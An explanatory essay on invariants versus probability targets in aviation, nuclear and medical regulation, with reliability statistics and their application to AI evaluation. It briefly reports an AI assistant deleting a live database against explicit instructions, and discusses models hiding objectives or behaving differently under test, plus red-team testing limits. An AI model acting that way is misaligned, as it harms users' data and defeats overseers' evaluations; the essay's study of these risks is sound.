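# Catastrophic failure in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, and the case for hard safety constraints

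## Losses that cannot be undone, and two ways of guarding against them

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine decide which aircraft, reactors, drugs and medical machines may be used. Most of the faults they deal with can be repaired or paid for. A few cannot, such as the loss of an airliner with everyone aboard, a large release of radioactive material, or a fatal dose from a radiotherapy machine. To prevent failures like these, regulators often require that certain conditions hold at all times, and do not accept good test results as enough. But drug approval rests mostly on average results, and in 2026 American nuclear regulation moved towards basing decisions on calculated risk.

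An average success rate doesn't show how much damage the failures do. Suppose a company can choose between two software assistants to look after its database. One garbles the layout of a report in one job out of ten. The other does 99 jobs in 100 perfectly and deletes the database on the hundredth. The second assistant has the higher success rate, 99% against 90%. In a similar real case, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database against explicit instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident as a reason to stop judging such systems by their average success.

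Rabanser and colleagues' remedy is to leave safety out of the average, which covers only consistency, robustness and predictability. The same problem remains within their safety score, which is one minus the frequency of violations times their mean severity, with the gravest violations weighted 1.0 and the mildest 0.25. An agent that does something disastrous in 1% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a trivial lapse in 4% of them. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat any deterioration in the safety figures as a matter for hard constraints.

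An *extreme-loss failure* is a failure whose harm is very large and which later good performance can neither undo nor make up for. A firm that deletes its database can recover in an afternoon, at some expense, if it has last night's backup, but without a backup it may go out of business. American aviation law, in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. The draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), counts a radioactive release as large if it would require protective measures outside the site with no limit in time or area. Medicine fits the definition less neatly, because a fatal overdose kills one person, and that harm is small compared with a reactor accident even though the patient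 loses everything.

*Behavioural assurance* is confidence based on how a system has performed in tests, trials or service, without relying on its internal design. For example, a drug can pass a clinical trial while nobody quite knows why it works. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, apply the term to the testing of AI models. They think such evidence is often adequate when the stakes are moderate and the claim can be split into parts that a tester can check, such as bias between demographic groups. They think it is inadequate to show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during the test produces the same results as a model that never had one.

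An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every state a system can reach, however unlikely a breach seems. Evidence for it has to come from the design, because no sample of runs covers every state. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw a similar distinction between two perspectives on computer systems. Under the dependability perspective, engineers must understand the critical parts almost completely and put simple, well-understood guards around anything too opaque to understand. Under the trustworthiness perspective, they place some confidence in the opaque part itself, based on how it was developed, analysed and tested. This matches behavioural assurance only loosely, because the evidence includes more than tests. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum.

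### What makes an invariant hold

Some invariants hold because physics makes it impossible to break them. ONR expects designers to aim for "inherently safe" plants, which remove a hazard or make the harm impossible, for instance by keeping the stock of a dangerous substance to a minimum. A site that stores too little toxic gas to hurt anyone beyond its fence cannot poison the next village, whatever the operators do with the gas. This guarantee does not depend on a failure rate, but it holds only while the stock stays that small. Similarly, the nuclear requirement of practical elimination obliges the operator to show that the worst accident sequences are physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. Seth and Sankarapu concede that aviation and medical-device regulation works partly because physics or chemistry limits what the equipment can do, and they see no such limit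 yet for the most advanced AI.

Other invariants are rules about designs. A manufacturer could physically build an airliner that crashes if one valve sticks, but the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), keeps such an aircraft out of service. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular on how to comply with the certification rules, an applicant must assume that any single element can fail on any flight "regardless of its probability", and the result must not be catastrophic. Apart from some narrow exceptions, the design is unacceptable even if the valve is calculated to stick only once in a trillion hours. This protection depends on the analysts having found every part whose failure alone could be catastrophic.

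A third sort of invariant needs a device to enforce it while the system runs. Some aeroplanes carry a stick pusher, which abruptly pushes the nose down if the pilot lets the wing meet the air at too steep an angle. Interlocks on medical machines work the same way, as do monitors that override a complex controller before it crosses a boundary. But the device is another part that can break. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who install a fire-suppression system have to worry about both the fire and the failure of the suppression system. An enforced invariant is therefore only as reliable as its device, which has some probability of failing.

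A *probability target* differs from all of these requirements because it permits the event at a stated rate. American law requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it during the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type. The FAA interprets this as a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that all aeroplanes of a modern type together make 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. Even at this very demanding limit, a failure condition would occur 0.15 times on average over the life of a type with the smaller total, and 1.5 times with the larger. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, and an aeroplane has many.

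British nuclear practice has targets too. ONR regards a total frequency above one in 100,000 a year as unacceptable for accidents at a site that would kill 100 people or more. It tells its inspectors not to seek further improvements once the frequency is below one in 10 million a year. Targets also fit the usual definition of safety better than invariants do. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how bad it is, and a safe system as one whose risk is below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on the setting, as the Wright brothers accepted risks that no airline passenger would.

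An accident that an invariant should have ruled out proves that there was a mistake in the design, the analysis or the device, whereas if only a numerical target covered the accident, the system may still have met the target. Regulators commonly impose both. For example, a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure.

### The arithmetic of ruin

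Ruin differs from other losses because it leaves no chance to recover. This is the usual reason given for choosing an invariant over a low enough target. It is a weaker reason than people tend to think, and a worked example shows how much weaker.

Policy A earns 10 a year but has a 1% chance each year of permanent ruin, which reduces its income to zero for that year and every later year. Policy B earns 9 a year and has no such risk. A has the higher expected income in year one, 9.9 against 9. But A earns its 10 in year $t$ only if it has survived all $t$ years, so its expected income that year is $10 \times 0.99^t$, and its expected total over $n$ years is $990 \times (1 - 0.99^n)$.

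| Years | Expected total, A | Total, B | Chance that A survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 9 | 99% |
| 10 | 95 | 90 | 90% |
| 20 | 180.3 | 180 | 82% |
| 50 | 391 | 450 | 61% |
| 100 | 628 | 900 | 37% |

A's expected total is higher than B's for the first twenty years and lower from then on. It never reaches 990, however long A runs, and B reaches 990 in year 110.

Nothing in this calculation calls for a rule against ruin. An expected value worked out over the whole period already charges A for every year it may not live to see, and it picks B unaided. The mistake lies in looking at one year, or at an average per job, and stopping there. Change the inputs and the same honest arithmetic picks A. With a yearly chance of ruin of 0.1%, A expects about 951 over the century and beats B comfortably; the break-even point is near 0.21%, or one in 470. Impatience matters as well. Someone who discounts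 future income at 10% a year, with no end date, should be exactly indifferent between the original two policies. (Ruin in this example costs only lost income. Adding deaths makes it far more expensive, but it remains a cost that one can enter in the sum.)

So the case for an invariant needs a second premise, that nobody can measure the small probability or trust the estimate they are given. In the example, the policy should be accepted if the yearly risk of ruin is 0.1% and refused if it is 1%. Ten years without ruin would happen 99% of the time at the lower risk and 90% of the time at the higher, so a clean decade does little to show which risk is the true one. The problem is far worse for a risk of one in a billion per hour, which testing alone cannot settle.

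A defender of calculated risk can fairly reply that one can still calculate with an uncertain probability by averaging over the candidate values. If 1% and 0.1% get equal weight, A's expected total is 789, so B is still the better choice without any appeal to invariants. A becomes better only for someone at least 84% sure that the lower figure is right. Without a record to base it on, that confidence is a judgement, and in certification the applicant who hopes to sell the product does the computations. An invariant takes that judgement out of the decision, but it also gives up some benefit every year. If A's true risk were one in a million, insisting on B would sacrifice about 100 over the century for almost no reduction in risk.

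Regulators seem to hold the second premise, at least in places. The FAA generally will not accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is uncertain. For escape slides and emergency lighting, it requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability instead of a probability, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine one. ONR allows its inspectors to concentrate on the hazard itself where the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain.

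Fairness is another reason for limits, since the people who benefit from a reactor or an airline are not always the ones it kills. ONR has a principle that no individual should bear an unacceptable risk. But this only supports a ceiling on each person's risk, which is a probability target rather than an invariant.

### Who decides, and what approval means

In the United States, the FAA approves large aeroplane designs by issuing type certificates. Under the certification rules in the eCFR, the applicant submits the design, test reports and computations. The FAA must then find that the aircraft meets the airworthiness requirements, or provides an equivalent level of safety where it falls short, and that no feature makes it unsafe for its category. If a design is too novel for the existing rules, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies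 aircraft in Europe and issues its own specifications for large aeroplanes, known as CS-25.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear plants, and the Atomic Energy Act requires it to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety. In Britain, ONR grants the licence, and the operator has a continuing legal duty to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable. ONR describes the British system as non-prescriptive, meaning that the operator proposes how to make the plant safe and inspectors judge the proposal. An existing plant that falls short of ONR's basic safety levels may keep running for a time if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safety standards against which national regulators check their own, but it does not license plants. ONR made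 this check for its 2026 draft principles. The final version was due in December, according to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

A British nuclear licence centres on the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors, states that the operator owns this document and must keep it consistent with the plant from design to decommissioning.

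In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies different tests to drugs and medical devices. It approves a drug when there is substantial evidence that the drug works and the FDA judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for the use on the label, so it can approve a drug that it knows will kill a few patients. For the riskiest devices, the law requires a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

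## What testing can show about very rare failures

A failure-free test puts an upper limit on a system's failure rate, and halving that limit takes a test twice as long. Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, with each hour independent of the rest. Its chance of running for $t$ hours without a failure is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. The upper limit is usually set at the rate that makes this chance 5%. Solving $e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05$ gives $\lambda = \ln 20 / t$, or about $3/t$. At any higher rate, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians often call the $3/t$ limit the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983.

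A tester therefore needs 3 billion hours without a failure to show a rate below one in a billion per hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to collect them. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts the total flying time of large commercial jets since 1959 at 1,969 million hours, excluding Soviet, Russian and Chinese models. Even if every one of those jets had carried the same computer and it had never failed, the record would be a third short of the hours needed. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

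The difficulty arises with any target that covers the operating life of every aeroplane of a type, as the American rule on catastrophic failure conditions does. If those aeroplanes fly $T$ hours between them, demonstrating even a rate of one failure per $T$ hours takes $3T$ failure-free hours. The manufacturer would have to fly three times the fleet's total lifetime hours in tests before selling the first aeroplane.

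### More copies, more debugging

In the 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure in software on which lives depend. They considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails.

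| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even these figures make the method look better than it is, because a test that ends at the first failure has a large chance of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one. Butler and Finelli also thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

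When a program fails a test, developers usually fix the bug and test again, and statistical models predict the repaired program's failure rate from the trend so far. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. For a program that takes ten inputs a second, the mission target is $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that target, and they would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd to appear. Across the six programs in the experiment, the predicted wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend holds for eleven orders of magnitude beyond the data.

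Debugging yields smaller gains over time because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show this in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new and possibly worse fault. The cautious course after a repair is to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recounts from work by Littlewood and Wright.

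Butler and Finelli do allow that testers can get much further with a system that takes few inputs and that they can run far faster than real time, because testing time depends on the number of inputs. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for one failure is 1.14 million years for a system that takes ten inputs a second, 32 years for one that takes an input every hour, and 16 days for one that takes an input every month. They doubt that this helps much in practice, because a digital flight control system takes ten inputs a second or more, slower systems usually do more work on each input, and somebody also has to check the answers.

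### The next thousand hours

The $3/t$ limit is a statement about a rate, but a passenger would rather know whether the system is going to fail from now on. Littlewood and Strigini answered this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a spread of beliefs about the rate, called the prior, and revises it in the light of the test. Take an observer who begins with no idea and treats every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, that observer's beliefs follow the density $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. Averaging the chance of surviving another $t$ hours over those beliefs gives

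$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\, d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

When $t$ equals $t_0$, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about one chance in a million of lasting a billion. Under the same beliefs, the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below $3/t_0$, so the two methods give the same bound. A different prior can change the result, but only if it is strong. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants a median life of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe that figure before the test begins.

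They did not think the target was unreasonable. If a critical system fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Yet 30 years without a failure in that fleet would only show that the rate is below 3.3 per 100 million hours, which is 33 times the target.

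Littlewood and Strigini saw two options. Regulators can accept that nobody can demonstrate the required reliability and decide on other grounds. The aviation industry's software standard took this approach. Its drafters found no way to estimate the probability of remaining errors that they could trust to the level required, so they set no numerical requirement. Littlewood and Strigini thought the good practice it recommended gave far less assurance than was needed. Alternatively, engineers can design the plant so that it never depends on software being that reliable. British nuclear guidance of the time did this, and did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

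### Targets that tests can reach

Some safety functions, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, act only on demand. Testing can readily show that such a function has a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands. According to *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015), this takes 30,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, or 46,000 for 99%. A reactor may go for years without needing an emergency shutdown, but testers can simulate one emergency after another.

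*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) calculates that 4.61 million successful tests support a claim of one failure in a million demands with 99% confidence. An automated rig in Ashmore's laboratory, at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine could finish in under eight minutes. The same machine could try every possible input of a small program within a day. Ashmore's example takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags, which makes 134 million combinations. If the program keeps no memory between runs and the checker has the right answer for every input, passing all the tests establishes an invariant by observation, without statistical inference.

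Ashmore also shows how analysts can misjudge risks when they don't estimate a program's chance of failure. Suppose an accident happens if one mechanical part fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The single part has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, and the backup has a 1 in 100 chance. Analysts who cannot measure the program's chance of failure often enter an absurdly small figure, such as $10^{-31}$, and conclude that they only need to worry about the single part. But if the program also fails 1 time in 100, independently of the backup, both fail together 1 time in 10,000, which makes them the greater danger. An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten would have caught the mistake. Ashmore concedes, however, that for software in continuous use, the same claim would require 4.61 million hours of testing, which is barely plausible.

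### The argument from possible perfection

A more ambitious reply relies on the fact that software does not wear out. A program with no dangerous fault will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this to explain how the certification of aircraft software can work at all. Let $p$ be the probability that the software is free of such faults, and $q$ its chance of failing on any one flight if it is not. Then

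$$P(\text{no failure in } n \text{ flights}) = p + (1-p)(1-q)^n.$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights, $n$, grows, but the first stays the same. Someone who is 99% sure that the software is fault-free can be at least 99% sure that it will run for a hundred flights, or a billion, without failing. This confidence comes from scrutiny of the requirements, design and code rather than from observing the software's behaviour.

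But passengers would also want some protection in case the software does have a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider software with a 10% chance of being faulty. They think most people would find the risk unacceptable if the fault caused a failure on 1% of flights. Flight tests can help to rule that out, but only if the analyst has some prior belief about $q$, and nobody has good grounds for one. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore assume the worst. If $q$ is large, the tests would probably have exposed the fault, and if $q$ is tiny, the fault hardly matters, so the most damaging value lies in between. They prove that assuming any fault has exactly that value of $q$ gives a forecast that cannot be too optimistic, provided that $p$ is right.

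Suppose that a safety system in a fleet of cars has run for a year without failing. If $p$, the probability that the software has no faults, was 0.5 at the start, the worst-case chance of a second year without failure, with the same amount of driving, is 83%. If $p$ was 0.9, it is 97%. Treating every value of $q$, the failure rate of faulty software, from 0 to 1 as equally likely can be badly misleading. It looks cautious because it implies that faulty software fails half the time on average, but a few successful runs nearly rule out failure rates that high. With $p$ at 0.5 and 1,000 demands without a failure, this assumption gives a 99.95% chance of surviving the next 1,000, compared with 83% in the worst case.

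Manufacturers can test an aircraft type for only a small fraction of the hours it will fly in service. Rushby's *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* puts feasible testing at about $10^5$ hours and operational life at about $10^9$. Rushby argues that a regulator needs confidence only in the first six months or so of service, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they become evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger, and the regulator can ground the fleet if something goes wrong. Researchers call this bootstrapping.

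How reassuring it is depends almost entirely on $p$. A dozen aircraft, each making four flights a day, would complete 9,000 flights in about six months. If they enter service after 1,000 test flights without a failure and $p$ is 0.9, the worst-case chance of getting through those 9,000 flights without a catastrophe is about 93%. It is hard to imagine a regulator knowingly accepting the remaining one-in-fourteen risk. If $p$ is 0.99, the worst-case chance rises to 99.3%. The true chance may be much better than the worst case, but the tests provide little evidence that it is.

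One source for a figure like 0.99 is the record of similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, an observer with no other information should give it a chance of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of succeeding again. Eight successes therefore justify 90% confidence in the next one, while 99% requires 98 successes. Nobody can be certain that the earlier products were faultless, but Strigini and Povyakalo show that the argument only requires them to be very nearly so. They acknowledge that general evidence on how well development methods work is not widely available. To fill this gap, Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many systems in every hundred that met a given set of objectives would ever fail, and counting how many had failed in service. They presented this as an experiment still to be done.

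The service record gives the argument some support. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite a 2011 paper by Rushby for the statement that nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure of software certified under the industry's standard. But software that faithfully carries out a mistaken requirement has not failed in this sense, so the record does not cover that danger. Also, a single failure traced to a design fault reduces $p$ to zero, and the argument no longer supports the forecast. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this sensitivity as a merit because it matches how owners usually respond when a supposedly faultless product fails, which is to take it out of service until they understand why.

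Researchers have since applied the method to self-driving cars. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) sets a lower limit above zero on the accident rate, because a tyre may burst at speed whatever the software does. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider bootstrapping inevitable for such cars and offer a way to limit the risk while there is still little evidence. Cars also receive new software after they go on sale. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ways to carry confidence over from the old version to the new, some of which assume that the change was an improvement.

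### Statistical certification of AI

Machine learning removes the usual grounds for a high $p$. Reviewers check aircraft software against written requirements and a visible design, and Rushby points out that a neural network has neither, only its training data. Levy and Perl propose to certify such networks from their behaviour alone. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then takes a sample of images, disturbs each one at random many times, and records how confident the network becomes in its strongest wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically adjusted to follow one, the developer can use the curve's tail to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. The developer averages these estimates over the images and adds a margin for sampling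 error using Hoeffding's inequality.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an emergency braking system and a target of one failure in a billion hours. They do not show that any real system meets this target, and the method's margin puts it out of reach. For $n$ images and 99% confidence, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln 100/(2n)}$. With a million images the margin is 0.15%, so the method cannot certify a failure rate below about one in 660. A margin of one in a billion would require about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images, whereas plain counting would require 4.6 billion trials without a failure. These rates are also per image, and a camera takes many images in an hour, so an hourly target requires an even lower rate per image.

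Levy and Perl admit that Hoeffding's margin is very conservative. The bell curve can give much smaller probabilities, but only by extrapolating into a region where the developer may have no data. In a check on text with random typing errors, its estimate was within 0.17 percentage points of an exact count. That error is small for a robustness score near 94%, but it would be 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

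Kaur's figures are easier to use and apply to tests in which people try to provoke a language model into harmful answers. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, a test of 299 prompts has less than a 5% chance of finding no harmful answers and wrongly passing the model. AdvBench, a standard set, has 520 prompts. For rarer harms, Kaur asks when a test that finds no harmful answers would at least halve the odds that a model has a given harm rate rather than half that rate. With 100,000 prompts, which Kaur takes as the upper limit, this is possible only for harm rates above about 1.4 in 100,000 prompts, or about 14,000 times one in a billion.

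A test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones can show more than a longer test. Suppose a method of attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, as much as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful response would if unsafe models caused harm once in a thousand prompts. Kaur chose these success rates for illustration, and the real rates would have to be measured on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

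AI agents can try again after a failure, so the value of a test in which the agent never succeeds also depends on whether it keeps its progress between attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider a dangerous task with four stages, where testers have tried each stage ten times and the agent has failed every time. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. By their main method, the test results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual stages if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but the results support it for only ten attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

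### When future use differs from the tests

All of these test-based figures assume that future use resembles the tests. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs must be identical to that in the tests, and give an example of why "very similar" is not enough. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, which engineers enter through a special combination of inputs. The manufacturer's operating records exclude that mode because it is not part of normal use. If the combination occasionally occurs by accident in a customer's plant, the software will stop doing its job each time, even if it has run elsewhere for millions of hours without failure.

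Sometimes the difference lies in something that nobody thought of as an input. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer had tried to make sure that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals, and had assured assessors that it did not. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Unnoticed failures also distort the calculations, because the formulas require the number of actual failures and the tester can count only the recorded ones.

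Another weak point is the assumption that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined the protection system of a nuclear plant and found that this assumption can make the result extremely optimistic. If successes tend to come in runs, a long clean record is quite likely even when the software fails too often. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example of how a hidden common factor misleads testers. Suppose some condition, perhaps a leaked password, is present in 1% of an agent's campaigns, and every step succeeds when it is present and fails when it is absent. Tests of single steps, each from a fresh start, will show a 1% success rate. A tester who assumes independence will estimate the chance of two steps succeeding in the same campaign as one in 10,000, when it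 is one in 100.

Their own certificate is valid only if the agent's chance of success at each stage, after any history, never exceeds its chance in the test, and they state that the test does not check this. An AI model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it would break this condition. Levy and Perl's certificate likewise stops being valid if conditions move outside the range the authority fixed. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a claim that software is fault-free is easier to apply to a new use, because it does not depend on how often each kind of demand arises. It still fails if the new use includes a kind of demand the analysts never considered.

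## Aviation: no single failure may cause a catastrophe

Test flying cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion per hour, so the evidence for an airliner's safety must come mainly from its design. The governing US rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers systems such as flight controls, hydraulics and electrical power. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) gave the rule its present wording and brought it close to the European rule. The FAA's circular *System Design and Analysis*, issued the same week, describes one accepted way to comply.

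### From functions to permitted probabilities

Before they look at any part, engineers list the functions of the aeroplane and of each system, such as stopping on the runway, and work out what would happen if each function was lost or went wrong. Each outcome is a failure condition, whatever combination of faults leads to it. The FAA expects engineers to allow for the weather, the phase of flight and the crew's workload. They must also consider failure conditions together, because several minor ones can be hazardous in combination.

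They then put each condition into one of five classes according to the harm it would do. Conditions in the more severe classes must have a lower probability of occurring.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | $10^{-3}$ or less ("probable") |
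| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | $10^{-5}$ or less ("remote") |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | $10^{-7}$ or less ("extremely remote") |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | $10^{-9}$ or less ("extremely improbable") |

These probabilities are averages for the whole fleet. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the life of all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. If a condition matters only during landing, they cannot average the risk over the whole flight, and must use the chance per flight as the chance per hour. Data on parts are seldom precise, so the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit for catastrophic conditions as "on the order of" one in a billion.

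### Two separate demands

A design can meet either the limit in the table or the ban on catastrophic single failures without meeting the other. The valve that sticks once in a trillion hours meets the limit but breaks the ban. An aeroplane with two independent pumps that each fail once in 10,000 hours might crash only if both fail during the same one-hour flight. No single pump failure is then catastrophic, but both pumps fail together once in 100 million flights, which is ten times the limit.

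The single-failure rule also covers common-cause failures, because the FAA counts any set of failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If two pumps share a power supply and losing it stops both, the loss of both counts as a single failure. Engineers look for shared causes in equipment installed close together, where one part could damage its neighbour. They also study outside events that could strike several systems at once, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike or lightning, and look for mistakes in design or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part.

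The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone. Under the circular, even a probability below one in a billion is not enough if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur. Early airliners already had to survive any single fault, and the FAA added numerical probabilities only in 1982, when aeroplanes had so many interacting systems that engineers needed help judging whether there was enough redundancy.

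The general rule, section 25.1309, did not contain the single-failure requirement for most of its history. According to the FAA, the requirement was removed by accident in 1970 and restored only in 2024. In the meantime, manufacturers kept observing it, and separate rules applied it to flight controls and later to engines.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, according to the FAA, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all the catastrophic failure conditions of Concorde's systems together should occur no more than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total proved onerous, so they assumed that an aeroplane had at most 100 such conditions and gave each an equal share:

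$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}.$$

The first two inputs were rough estimates and the third was a convenient assumption. An aeroplane with 500 catastrophic conditions, all exactly at the limit, would comply with the rule for each one but have five times the original total. The British regulators never applied the figure to single failures, which they did not allow to be catastrophic, however unlikely.

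The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed with them, together with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, have been acceptably safe in service. It does not use the derivation above to defend the one-in-a-billion figure, and it denies that the values are goals for the accident rate. One in a billion is therefore a working figure that experience has not discredited but nobody has shown to be right.

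### Failures that stay hidden

An average over the fleet can hide an aeroplane in a dangerous state. If a backup fails without the crew knowing, which is called a latent failure, the aeroplane flies normally, but one more failure would destroy it. The FAA acknowledged that its earlier rules did not prevent the agency from certifying a design that could get into this state.

The circular includes a worked example of a fault tree, a diagram that traces a catastrophe back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The example has seven combinations and a flight time of 2.5 hours. The probability that a hidden fault is present is roughly its hourly failure rate multiplied by the number of hours between checks.

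| Combination | Rate of the fault that completes it, per hour | Probability of the other fault or faults | Probability of catastrophe per flight | Under the 2024 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4 \times 10^{-3}$, hidden | $1.0 \times 10^{-9}$ | Fails |
| 2 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$, hidden | $5.0 \times 10^{-10}$ | Fails |
| 3 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | The same hidden fault as in 2 | $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | Fails |
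| 4 | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$, hidden | $2.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | Passes |
| 5 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, not hidden | $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | Not covered |
| 6 | $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$, hidden | $1.6 \times 10^{-12}$ | Passes |
| 7 | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4 \times 10^{-3}$ and $5 \times 10^{-4}$, both hidden | $1.0 \times 10^{-10}$ | Not covered |

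The seven probabilities add up to about $2.2 \times 10^{-9}$ per flight, or $8.9 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour. That is below the one-in-a-billion limit, and no single failure is catastrophic, so the design would have complied before 2024. It fails now because the revised rule adds two limits for cases where two failures can cause a catastrophe and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight.

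One limit is that the hidden fault must have a probability of no more than one in 1,000. In combination 1, the hidden fault occurs four times in a million hours and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours. Just before a check, about one aeroplane in 250 is flying with the fault. Checking every 250 hours would bring the probability down to one in 1,000.

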